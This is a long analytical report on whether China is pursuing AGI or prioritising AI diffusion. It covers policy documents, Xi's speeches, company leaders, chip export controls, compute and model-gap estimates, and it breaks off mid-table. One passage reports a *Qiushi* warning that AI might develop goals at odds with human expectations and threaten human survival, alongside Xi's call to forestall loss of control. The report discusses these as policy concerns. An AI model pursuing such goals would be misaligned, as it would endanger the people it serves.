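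This ambiguity affects Johnson's argument most, because he relies heavily on local programmes with 通用人工智能 in their names. Two of these were competitions for innovative applications, one held in Inner Mongolia in December 2023 with more than 120 companies and one in Anhui with more than 300 teams. The city of Beijing issued more ambitious measures in 2023, which included research on brain-inspired and embodied AI. Johnson regards them as the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. Chan found little to distinguish them from ordinary AI policy, since most of the support was for computing power, data, models and applications.

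### From the 2017 plan to the AI+ Opinions

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) set the goal of making China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. It called for a "first-mover advantage" and for major breakthroughs in areas such as brain-inspired and swarm intelligence. It also instructed developers to focus on applications, long before AI+.

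According to Chan, 通用人工智能 appears only once in the 2017 plan, in a passing reference to research on mathematical models and theories. Johnson treats that mention as the start of a continuous policy. A single mention is weak evidence that Beijing was aiming for human-level AI, but the rest of the plan makes it hard to argue that Beijing has never cared about leading in the technology itself.

On April 25, 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since October 2018. The headline of Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), includes Xi's instruction to be "strongly oriented toward applications." Xi also said that China needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools if it was to "win superiority" in AI, and that it had to master advanced chips and basic software.

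Rinehart and Johnson both use this session as evidence. Rinehart quotes what Xi said about data, industry and international cooperation but leaves out the passage on superiority and basic theory. Johnson quotes that passage but not the instruction in the headline. Together, Xi's remarks show that he wanted both applications and basic research, which fits CSET's view better than Rinehart's. They don't show that he wanted AGI. The summary never mentions it, and a country could win superiority in AI by having the best chips, robots and industrial software.

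Xi's other remarks from that month are no clearer. According to Geopolitechs (2025), Premier Li Qiang later recalled that Xi, on a visit to Shanghai, had described AI as on the verge of explosive growth. An American researcher might take this to mean AI that improves itself faster and faster, but it could also describe a booming industry.

The AI+ Opinions followed in August without mentioning AGI, but the State Council did expect AI to bring a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces and wanted it to speed up major scientific discoveries. Johnson argues that by setting targets for smart devices and agents, the State Council in effect made "applied AGI" a national benchmark. This stretches the term a long way, because an assistant that books train tickets would count towards the target for agents, but nobody in the American debate would call it AGI.

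The AI+ directive's omission of AGI doesn't prove much either. The directive is about getting AI into use, so there was little reason to discuss a technology that doesn't exist yet. The Action Plan also doesn't mention AGI. If leaving AGI out showed that China isn't trying to build it, it would show the same about the United States.

### The phrase in the Five-Year Plan

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030, came out in March 2026. It carries more weight than a speech because it shapes budgets and the incentives of officials. One sentence encourages innovation in several kinds of AI, including agents and embodied AI, and ends with the words 探索通用人工智能发展路径. Translators have rendered the phrase in different ways:

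| Source | English version |
|---|---|
| Xinhua, on the draft plan | "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence" |
| EUCLERA, in its translation of the plan | "exploring pathways towards general AI" |
| Trivium China | "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" |
| AI Safety in China | "exploring pathways towards AGI development" |
| Costigan, for DigiChina | "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI" |

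Xinhua is the state news agency, so its translation "artificial general intelligence" suggests officials don't mind foreigners reading the Chinese phrase that way. The translator may also have just taken the term from a dictionary.

In its next sentence, EUCLERA's *15th Five-Year Plan*, an English translation, calls for developing general-purpose large language models alongside models for particular industries. China already has general-purpose models, so it would be strange to explore paths towards 通用人工智能 if the term meant only those. This suggests that the term refers to something more advanced. However, the Chinese phrase has no word for "towards". It literally means "explore general AI development paths", which could also describe exploring how to develop something further when an early version already exists.

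Analysts mostly agree that the wording is cautious. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the plan's reference to AGI the first explicit one in a major national policy document, which is true only if the passing mention in 2017 doesn't count. It says "explore" may mean that Beijing isn't convinced that making today's models larger is the only way to more general AI, or that it doesn't want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. Costigan notes that the government's 2026 work report didn't mention AGI, and infers that Beijing considers it worth pursuing over several years but not urgent.

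*China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the LessWrong forum, notes that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. The post concludes that the drafters probably don't understand how important AGI would be. But they may understand the idea well and not expect AGI soon.

A passage that has attracted less attention lists scientific breakthroughs that China should aim for. Under brain science, the drafters promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", using the verb "build" rather than "explore". This supports CSET's argument that China is trying more than one route, and people who look only at the famous phrase miss this evidence. Still, it is one item in a long list that also includes a deep-sea space station and defences against asteroids.

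The plan's discussion of AI is mostly about how to use it. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the tone "remarkably subdued" for a country with so many leading models. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another contributor to DigiChina's collection, is more impressed by the plan's ambition. He counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan, and notes that it talks of winning the "strategic initiative" in fierce international competition. The drafters clearly want China to compete hard in AI, but AGI is a very small part of the plan.

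### Xi's speech and the warning in *Qiushi*

Xi spoke about AI at greater length on July 17, 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, praises AI+ and open-source development, and wants "all sectors and businesses" to benefit. He never mentions AGI or superintelligence.

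The comparison fits Chan's view that Beijing sees AI as a powerful general-purpose technology rather than a break in human history. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, however, writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. Both could be right if Chinese leaders expect AI to matter more than electricity did but to spread in much the same way.

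Xi also asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", and called for measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a set of expert reactions, Arcesati says this was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI in particular. She cautions that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thinks officials used to treat the safety of general models as a distant problem because Chinese models were far behind, but are taking it more seriously as the gap closes.

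*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went much further in mid-November, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The journal didn't call for slowing down, and some readers take the warning as its own opinion and not a change of policy.

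In February, Chan wrote that official statements generally gave no sign of expecting AGI soon. The article in *Qiushi* has since made it harder to argue that nobody near the top takes the American scenarios seriously. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that people who fear AGI must believe in it. That may be so, but a government can believe a technology is possible and fear it without trying to build it. Beijing might mainly be worried about what American companies, or its own, will do.

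Speeches like Xi's are also weak evidence of domestic priorities because they are addressed to foreign officials. Xi was speaking at the launch of China's new international AI organisation, where a promise to reach superintelligence first would have been out of place.

### What the companies want

Chinese company heads have been much more direct. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI", using the English abbreviation. Yang Zhilin says he named Moonshot after his mission to reach AGI. Zhang Peng, who runs the AI company Zhipu, says its founders set it up to find out what AGI ultimately is, not just to make money. Yan Junjie of the model developer MiniMax has compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's retreat of the 1930s.

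Eddie Wu of Alibaba has given the fullest account. In a speech in autumn 2025, he said AGI was certain and would be only a starting point for superintelligence that can improve itself. In separate remarks quoted by ChinaTalk, he argued that because wages make up about half of the world's economic output, an AI that could do most of what people do would create the world's largest industry.

Such statements are good evidence that the companies' leaders take AGI seriously, but they also help attract researchers and investors. Wu also has computing power to sell. Not every Chinese company agrees. Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI has moved away from building its own foundation models.

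Chinese executives also tend to expect AGI later than Americans do, according to Chan. In a rare public warning about jobs, a senior DeepSeek researcher said AI might take over human work within 10 to 20 years. Chinese executives are also less worried about coming second. A company that expects to copy a breakthrough can aim for AGI without trying to get there first, and Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, has argued that once somebody proves a technical approach works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better.

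This may be changing. By November 2026, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea", as jacquesthibs reports. His impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Wu's speech a year earlier was an exception.

### Where state money goes

If Beijing shared these ambitions, it would probably fund them. DeepSeek's money came from its parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer, though state-led funds did invest in Zhipu in March 2025. Liang met both Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, but ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that the best seats at the meeting with Xi went to hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD. The Skeptic adds that the government work report that followed included AI+, wider use of large models,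 and AI phones and computers, but nothing on AGI.

The largest sum in ChinaTalk's debate is the 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) in a five-year Bank of China programme from January 2025. The Believer stresses that the bank's chairman called large models a pillar of national security and named computing centres as a priority. But the programme also covers robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and drones, and the total includes loans, insurance and investment. The Skeptic expects a state bank to prefer safe, mature technologies. If so, a lab seeking billions for an uncertain training run would probably find it harder to get funding than a factory buying robots.

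Some programmes do have AGI in their names. After the 2023 Politburo meeting, MIIT made 通用人工智能 (general artificial intelligence) one of the subjects of a funding round, along with the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. American companies were building clusters of around 100,000.

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is stronger evidence of a state interest in AGI. Zhu Songchun, a computer vision expert, returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, to found it in 2020 with backing from the city government and the science ministry. Its task is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities, so the translation is not in doubt here. According to BIGAI's brochure (2026), the institute and Peking University set up a national key laboratory for general AI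 in 2023. The education ministry supported a related training programme the same year. In 2024, the institute presented a virtual little girl called Tongtong as the world's first general intelligent agent.

Chinese public bodies have therefore paid for research on AGI in the full sense for years, so Beijing has at least some interest in it. But governments fund many kinds of long-term research without racing to finish it, and a research institute with a national laboratory falls far short of a crash programme.

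Most government support reaches companies in other ways. Charles Sun of Yale, writing for DigiChina, describes a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in public procurement, and energy subsidies that reportedly halve power costs for some data centres that use Chinese chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips partly because public-sector customers expect it. Sun says the state doesn't tell companies which models to build. It makes some choices more profitable. The incentives he describes favour using Chinese hardware and serving paying customers, not progress towards AGI.

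### What a race would look like

Public documents are good evidence of what Beijing wants from ministries, provinces and companies, because officials can't carry out orders they haven't seen. But they would probably not reveal anything Beijing wants to keep secret, and a military AGI project would not appear in a directive to civilian ministries. Officials may also play down their ambitions when speaking to foreign audiences. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang promised that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition", which ChinaTalk's Believer dismisses as diplomacy.

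Chan doubts that Beijing is hiding a race to AGI. Officials and state research institutes use the term openly, and a government with such a secret would probably tell company heads to stop talking about AGI in public. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since a secret project could exist alongside the companies' public ones. A better reason for doubt is that a project on the scale of the American labs would need enormous numbers of chips, and these are hard to hide. Chan suggests three signs to watch for:

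| Sign | What Beijing would do in a race | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Imported chips | Let companies buy as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible | Limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers |
| Computing power | Take over companies' data centres and pool their chips | Begun a long-term network to make better use of scattered data centres; planned feasibility studies for very large clusters |
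| Openness | Keep the best models secret | Continued to promote open source, including in Xi's July speech |

These signs would reveal a sprint to AGI, but not a slower pursuit of it. A government that expected AGI in 15 years and wanted to build it on Chinese chips would also restrict imports now to help its own industry. Some of the signs could also have other causes. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China notes in DigiChina's reactions to Xi's speech that Chinese companies may stop releasing their models just to earn more from them, because training is becoming so expensive. Media reports in 2026 suggested that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open models, but Arcesati could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or about losing know-how.

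Computing power is the most useful of the three. ChinaTalk's two debaters disagree over whether China lacks the chips for a large AGI project or lacks belief in one. The Skeptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them across many small data centres. AGI research and everyday applications compete for the same chips, so if Beijing took them away from hospitals, factories and local governments and gave them to one or two labs for training, it would be putting AGI ahead of AI+. So far its policy points the other way. Under the Five-Year Plan, as translated by EUCLERA, officials are to make computing power cheaper and easier to get for small and medium-sized companies.

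## Chips, money and the gap between the best models

China may emphasise applications because its leaders think they matter most, or because the country lacks the chips and money to compete at the frontier. In the first case, China would use extra chips to run AI for more people, while in the second it would use them to train bigger models.

Eric Schmidt attributes China's focus to shortages of chips and capital. He says American export controls keep out the chips, and Chinese capital markets are too shallow to fund data centres on the scale that a bet on AGI needs. Chan gives the same two reasons, and told a House committee in April 2026 that they constrain start-ups in particular.

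This describes Chinese companies well but the Chinese government less well, because it spent much of 2026 restricting purchases of Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let China buy.

### Chips for training

American export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines began in 2022. Without the best machines, Chinese factories can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Since December 2024 the controls have also covered high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data.

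Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, has estimated the effect on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The estimate is in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022.

| Estimated output in 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

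Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but together they provide less than 4% as much computing power. Memory is the tightest limit. Chinese firms stockpiled foreign memory before the controls and smuggled in more afterwards, but Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The gap between the two companies only approximates the gap between the two countries, since China has other chip designers and Nvidia sells worldwide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compared the countries directly and put the American share of the world's AI supercomputing at about 75% and China's at 15%, but those figures date from early 2025.

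To train a frontier model, a lab needs tens of thousands of chips working on one calculation and constantly exchanging results. Chips sit idle while waiting for data, so slow connections and unreliable software waste a lot of computing power. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they never completed a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

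Meituan, a food-delivery company, may have trained a competitive model entirely on Chinese chips. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that the company did this with LongCat 2.0, released in June. Meituan says it used 50,000 of the chips, and *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China) examines whether that is technically plausible.

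Most Chinese labs still use Nvidia chips when they can. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation that Washington bars from China. Some of that training may have taken place in data centres abroad, a route that the Commerce Department's November rule on remote access is meant to close.

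### Chips for users

Diffusion also requires chips, because a chip has to run the model whenever somebody asks an assistant a question. Running the model is called inference. The chip first processes the question, which is mostly arithmetic. It then generates the answer piece by piece, and memory speed matters more at this stage because the chip repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory.

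Huawei designed its newest chip, the Ascend 950, around this difference. One version processes the questions using slower memory that is easier to obtain, and another writes the answers using fast memory, which is scarce. Epoch assumes that the second version costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's chip does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two provide the same memory speed per dollar. Chinese chips are therefore better substitutes for running models than for training them.

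Chinese chipmakers don't produce enough chips, though. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge, told Egypt Independent that Chinese developers "can't get the volume" from domestic chipmakers. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to offer its V4 Pro model to most of its customers. Small models need less computing power, so a shortage doesn't stop a factory from using AI. But agents that work for hours use far more computing power than a chatbot answering one question, and AI+ calls for agents almost everywhere by 2030.

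China is better placed than the United States on electricity. VandeHei cites a BloombergNEF estimate that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the US over the next five years.

### Money and data centres

American companies are spending far more than Chinese ones. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives planned capital spending for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, or as much as $740 billion in total. Goldman Sachs projected that Chinese internet companies would spend $70 billion on data centres in 2026, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post from a data-centre supplier. The real ratio is probably less than ten to one, because the American figure includes things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses,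 and the Chinese figure covers only internet companies.

Schmidt's point about capital markets applies more to start-ups than to China's largest companies. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026). Companies that can place such an order lack good chips more than they lack money. Start-ups can't spend on that scale, and Singer found that Chinese venture funding for AI was at a ten-year low in mid-2025.

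Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published on November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies nearly 1.2 million for Colossus 2.

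Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028. But it also found that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, Horinger will have only about 3% of the largest site's capacity by early 2028.

Comparing single sites is most informative about training, since a company can answer customers' questions from many small data centres. China has also connected computing centres in 40 cities through a network that its operators claim is 98% as efficient as a single site, according to Introl. If that held for frontier training, it would matter much less that China's chips are scattered, but Introl is a supplier, and its blog is weak evidence for such a large claim.

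### The H200s that Beijing held back

After trade negotiations in 2025, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, an Nvidia chip from the generation before Blackwell. The US government eased its licensing policy in January 2026 and approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The H200 is behind Nvidia's best chips but better for training than anything a Chinese company makes.

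Beijing then restricted imports. In July, officials reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number of chips for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favour Chinese chips for inference. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting approval.

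An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100 and has more memory. The chips in Hong Kong therefore had roughly two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei will produce in 2026, and seven times as much as Horinger.

Chinese companies badly wanted these chips. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October an unofficial seller was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. But Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware.

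On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion of chips from that generation in one quarter. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters story.

Beijing's limits on chip imports are strong evidence that Washington is not alone in restricting China's computing power. They are weaker evidence that Beijing doesn't care about the frontier, because officials gave priority to training when they let chips in. Officials also let companies keep H200s abroad, which suggests that they object less to Chinese labs using Nvidia chips than to Chinese data centres depending on them.

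### How far behind Chinese models are

Published estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models range from about two months to nine or more, and some analysts say the gap has closed. Two measurements from 2026 explain most of the disagreement.

CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It gave every model an ability score θ and every task a difficulty score δ, chosen so that the probability of a model solving a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro had about the same ability as GPT-5, an American model that OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

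On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the same model looked about as good as American models that were two months old. It scored 90% on a public set of science questions, close to the 96% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train their models towards public tests, so the private ones are probably the better guide. CAISI has a national interest in the result, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the scores.

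The second measurement is of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) used two indexes to compare it with US models. K3 was one to three months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. It was four to six months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers a wider range of skills and adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark.

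Both results measure the gap backwards, by how long ago American models were as good as K3 was in July. The blogger also measured it forwards, by estimating how long Chinese models would take to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April, with central estimates of 8.6 to 11 months. The forward gap is longer than the backward one when the leader is speeding up.

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap in months |
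|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 with earlier American models | 1.2–2.9 |
| CAISI, benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier American models | About 2 |
| Epoch AI, open and closed models | May 2026 | Best open-weight models with best closed ones since January | 4 on average |
| scaling01, Epoch index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 with earlier American models | 4.4–6.1 |
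| Epoch AI, by country | Data to December 2025 | Best Chinese models with best American ones since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, its own benchmarks | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier American models | About 8 |
| scaling01, forward-looking | July 2026 | Forecast of when Chinese models match Mythos Preview | 8.6–11 |

Later reports disagree just as much. A Mozilla report in September put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) gave a figure of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. After K3's release, Ryan Fedasiuk of AEI published a report entitled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's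 *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

Other analysts measure the gap in percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in the spring (*US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance*, Caixin Global, 2026), and China Daily reported a gap of around 3% in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

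Such figures can make a large difference look small. On one mathematics test in CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 99% and DeepSeek 96%, so DeepSeek got four times as many problems wrong.

The gap also depends on the task. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 far behind the best American models at cyberattack tasks, a week after it had beaten them in tests of web page design. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its release.

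Five to eight months is the most defensible estimate for mid-2026 of the gap in general ability between the best American and Chinese models. VandeHei found a consensus of about half a year among experts in September.

### Keeping up with less computing power

That lag is surprisingly short for a country with so much less computing power. Distillation is one explanation, because training on a stronger model's answers costs much less than working out how to produce them.

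Anthropic has reported large-scale distillation of its models by three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar activity, according to Brookings. The White House responded with a policy memorandum in April 2026, and the three companies set up a joint system to prevent such distillation. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that the whole industry accepts distillation as a normal technique.

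The accusations come from competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much distillation has helped. The blogger scaling01 found that Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025. Distillation could explain this, but scaling01 thought it could also be easier to catch up than to lead. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at cyberattacks. That is plausible, because safeguards on American companies' public models limit answers about cyberattacks, and a lab can't copy answers it never receives. For the same reason, distillation can't make a lab's model better than the ones it copies, and labs can't use it to copy models that American companies haven't released.

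The evidence for real efficiency gains is better. In the data behind its country comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about one-sixteenth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi scored 145 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but even a large error would leave a big difference. Kimi scored about the same as o4-mini, a small OpenAI model released seven months earlier, so Moonshot's efficiency gain came at a level of ability that others had already reached.

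Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that the labs with the most computing power usually make most of the important discoveries, and that labs with less keep up by replicating them.

Some of the apparent efficiency may come from undisclosed computing power. American officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwell chips, and CFR points out that DeepSeek named the chips it used in its report on V3 but not in its report on V4. Low prices don't settle whether the efficiency is real. DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of CAISI's seven tests, but the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

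Moonshot relied less on efficiency for K3, because it had enough chips to build a bigger model, as American labs do. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. According to scaling01, it still reasons less efficiently than American models.

### Choice or constraint

Chinese companies behave as if they are constrained. They pay triple for H200 chips, train abroad and build larger models when they can. Many of their founders want AGI. DW says American chip curbs led Chinese companies to prioritise open models built on "good enough" technology. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, makes the more cautious claim that China is constrained "to some extent".

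The State Council was already telling developers to focus on applications in 2017, five years before the export controls, so the controls can't have started the government's interest in applications. A chip shortage may have strengthened it. But a preference for applications doesn't explain the H200 limits, since hospitals and factories could have used that computing power too. Beijing accepted less AI of every kind in the short run so that its own chip industry would have customers.

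China chose this approach, but export controls made it more attractive. China has seen Washington ban a chip, allow it and then tighten the rules on foreign data centres, so it has good reason not to let its economy depend on that chip.

Each explanation predicts something different:

| Main reason for China's focus | If Washington loosens controls | If Chinese chips improve |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of chips and money | Labs buy all they can and train larger models | Labs pool the new chips for frontier training |
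| Preference for applications | Imports rise, mostly to run models for users | Most new chips serve businesses and public services |
| Independence from American chips | Beijing limits imports even when companies want more | Beijing restricts imports further and both uses grow |

The H200 episode was a modest test of the middle column. The companies tried to buy the chips, as the shortage explanation predicts, but Beijing put independence first and stopped them.

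A larger offer of chips might turn out differently. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and warns that Chinese labs would use it to close the gap. The concern about the labs is reasonable, but Beijing would first have to let the chips in. If Chinese officials became convinced that American AI was about to pull far ahead, they could drop their import limits much faster than Huawei could build factories.

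The test in the last column will take longer. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch expects Huawei's output in 2030 to be only 12–18% of what Nvidia will produce in 2028. An early sign could be how Huawei uses a building in Horinger, which it plans to open in about February 2028 with room for 100,000 of its newer chips. It could rent the chips to thousands of businesses or give most of them to one lab for a single training run.

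## Which country is putting AI to use faster

The argument for diffusion favours China only if China is spreading AI faster than the United States, and the available data don't settle whether it is. China has more AI users in total, has added them faster and runs far more factory robots. The United States appears to be ahead in using AI for office work, and its firms use cloud computing more. Comparisons of firms are the least reliable, because the two governments ask different questions of different businesses. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, also finds it unclear whether China has an advantage in diffusion.

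### People who use AI

The best-known Chinese figure comes from CNNIC, which compiles the country's official internet statistics. Its *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026) reports that 602 million people, or 42.8% of the population, were using generative AI in December 2025. This counts anyone who had used it at least once in the previous six months. By June 2026 the number had passed 700 million and the share 50%, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026), though the Chinese-language announcement, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026), describes the newer figure as an estimate.

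The closest American equivalent is a Census Bureau household survey from June 2025, in which 57% of adults reported that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). CNNIC's figure for the same month was 36.5%. The American survey counts use by anyone in the household, which raises its figure. CNNIC's six-month window raises the Chinese figure, but its base includes small children and 279 million people who don't use the internet, which lowers it.

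Microsoft's estimates are easier to compare because they use the same measure, the share of working-age people who use AI, across 147 economies (MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026)). In November 2025, Microsoft put this share at 26.3% in the United States and 15.4% in China. CSIS calculates that this would mean 58 million American users and 150 million Chinese users. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports that the American share had reached 33.0% by the second quarter of 2026, but was only the 21st highest.

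CNNIC's total for China in mid-2025 was more than 500 million, more than three times Microsoft's. Different age limits and time periods probably explain some of the gap. As an American software company, Microsoft may also have limited data on Chinese phone apps, which 86% of Chinese users rely on. If it is missing many of these users, the American lead per person could be much smaller than it looks, or nonexistent.

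China's growth is easier to establish. CNNIC's figure for China was 17.7% in December 2024 and nearly tripled over the next 18 months. Microsoft's figure for the United States rose by about a quarter between the two releases.

### Firms that use AI

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks 200,000 American businesses, drawn from a panel of 1.2 million, whether they have used AI in any of their functions in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in late September and early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

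Older results aren't comparable with newer ones because the U.S. Census Bureau broadened its question about AI use in November 2025. As Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the earlier question was about AI in "producing goods or services", so a furniture maker that used AI only for its accounts could truthfully answer no. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026, and much of that increase must come from the new wording. The survey changed its wording again on October 19, 2026, to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", in line with Trump's new name for AI, and this could also affect the results.

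Other measures give far higher figures for American firms, mostly because they cover different firms. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, measures how many of its customers pay for an AI product. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the result as more than half of all businesses, but *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that it covers only businesses in Ramp's own sample. Benaich also discusses a McKinsey survey in which 36% of respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses the bureau's own survey but also weights firms by number of employees.

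| Source and date | Who is in the sample | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
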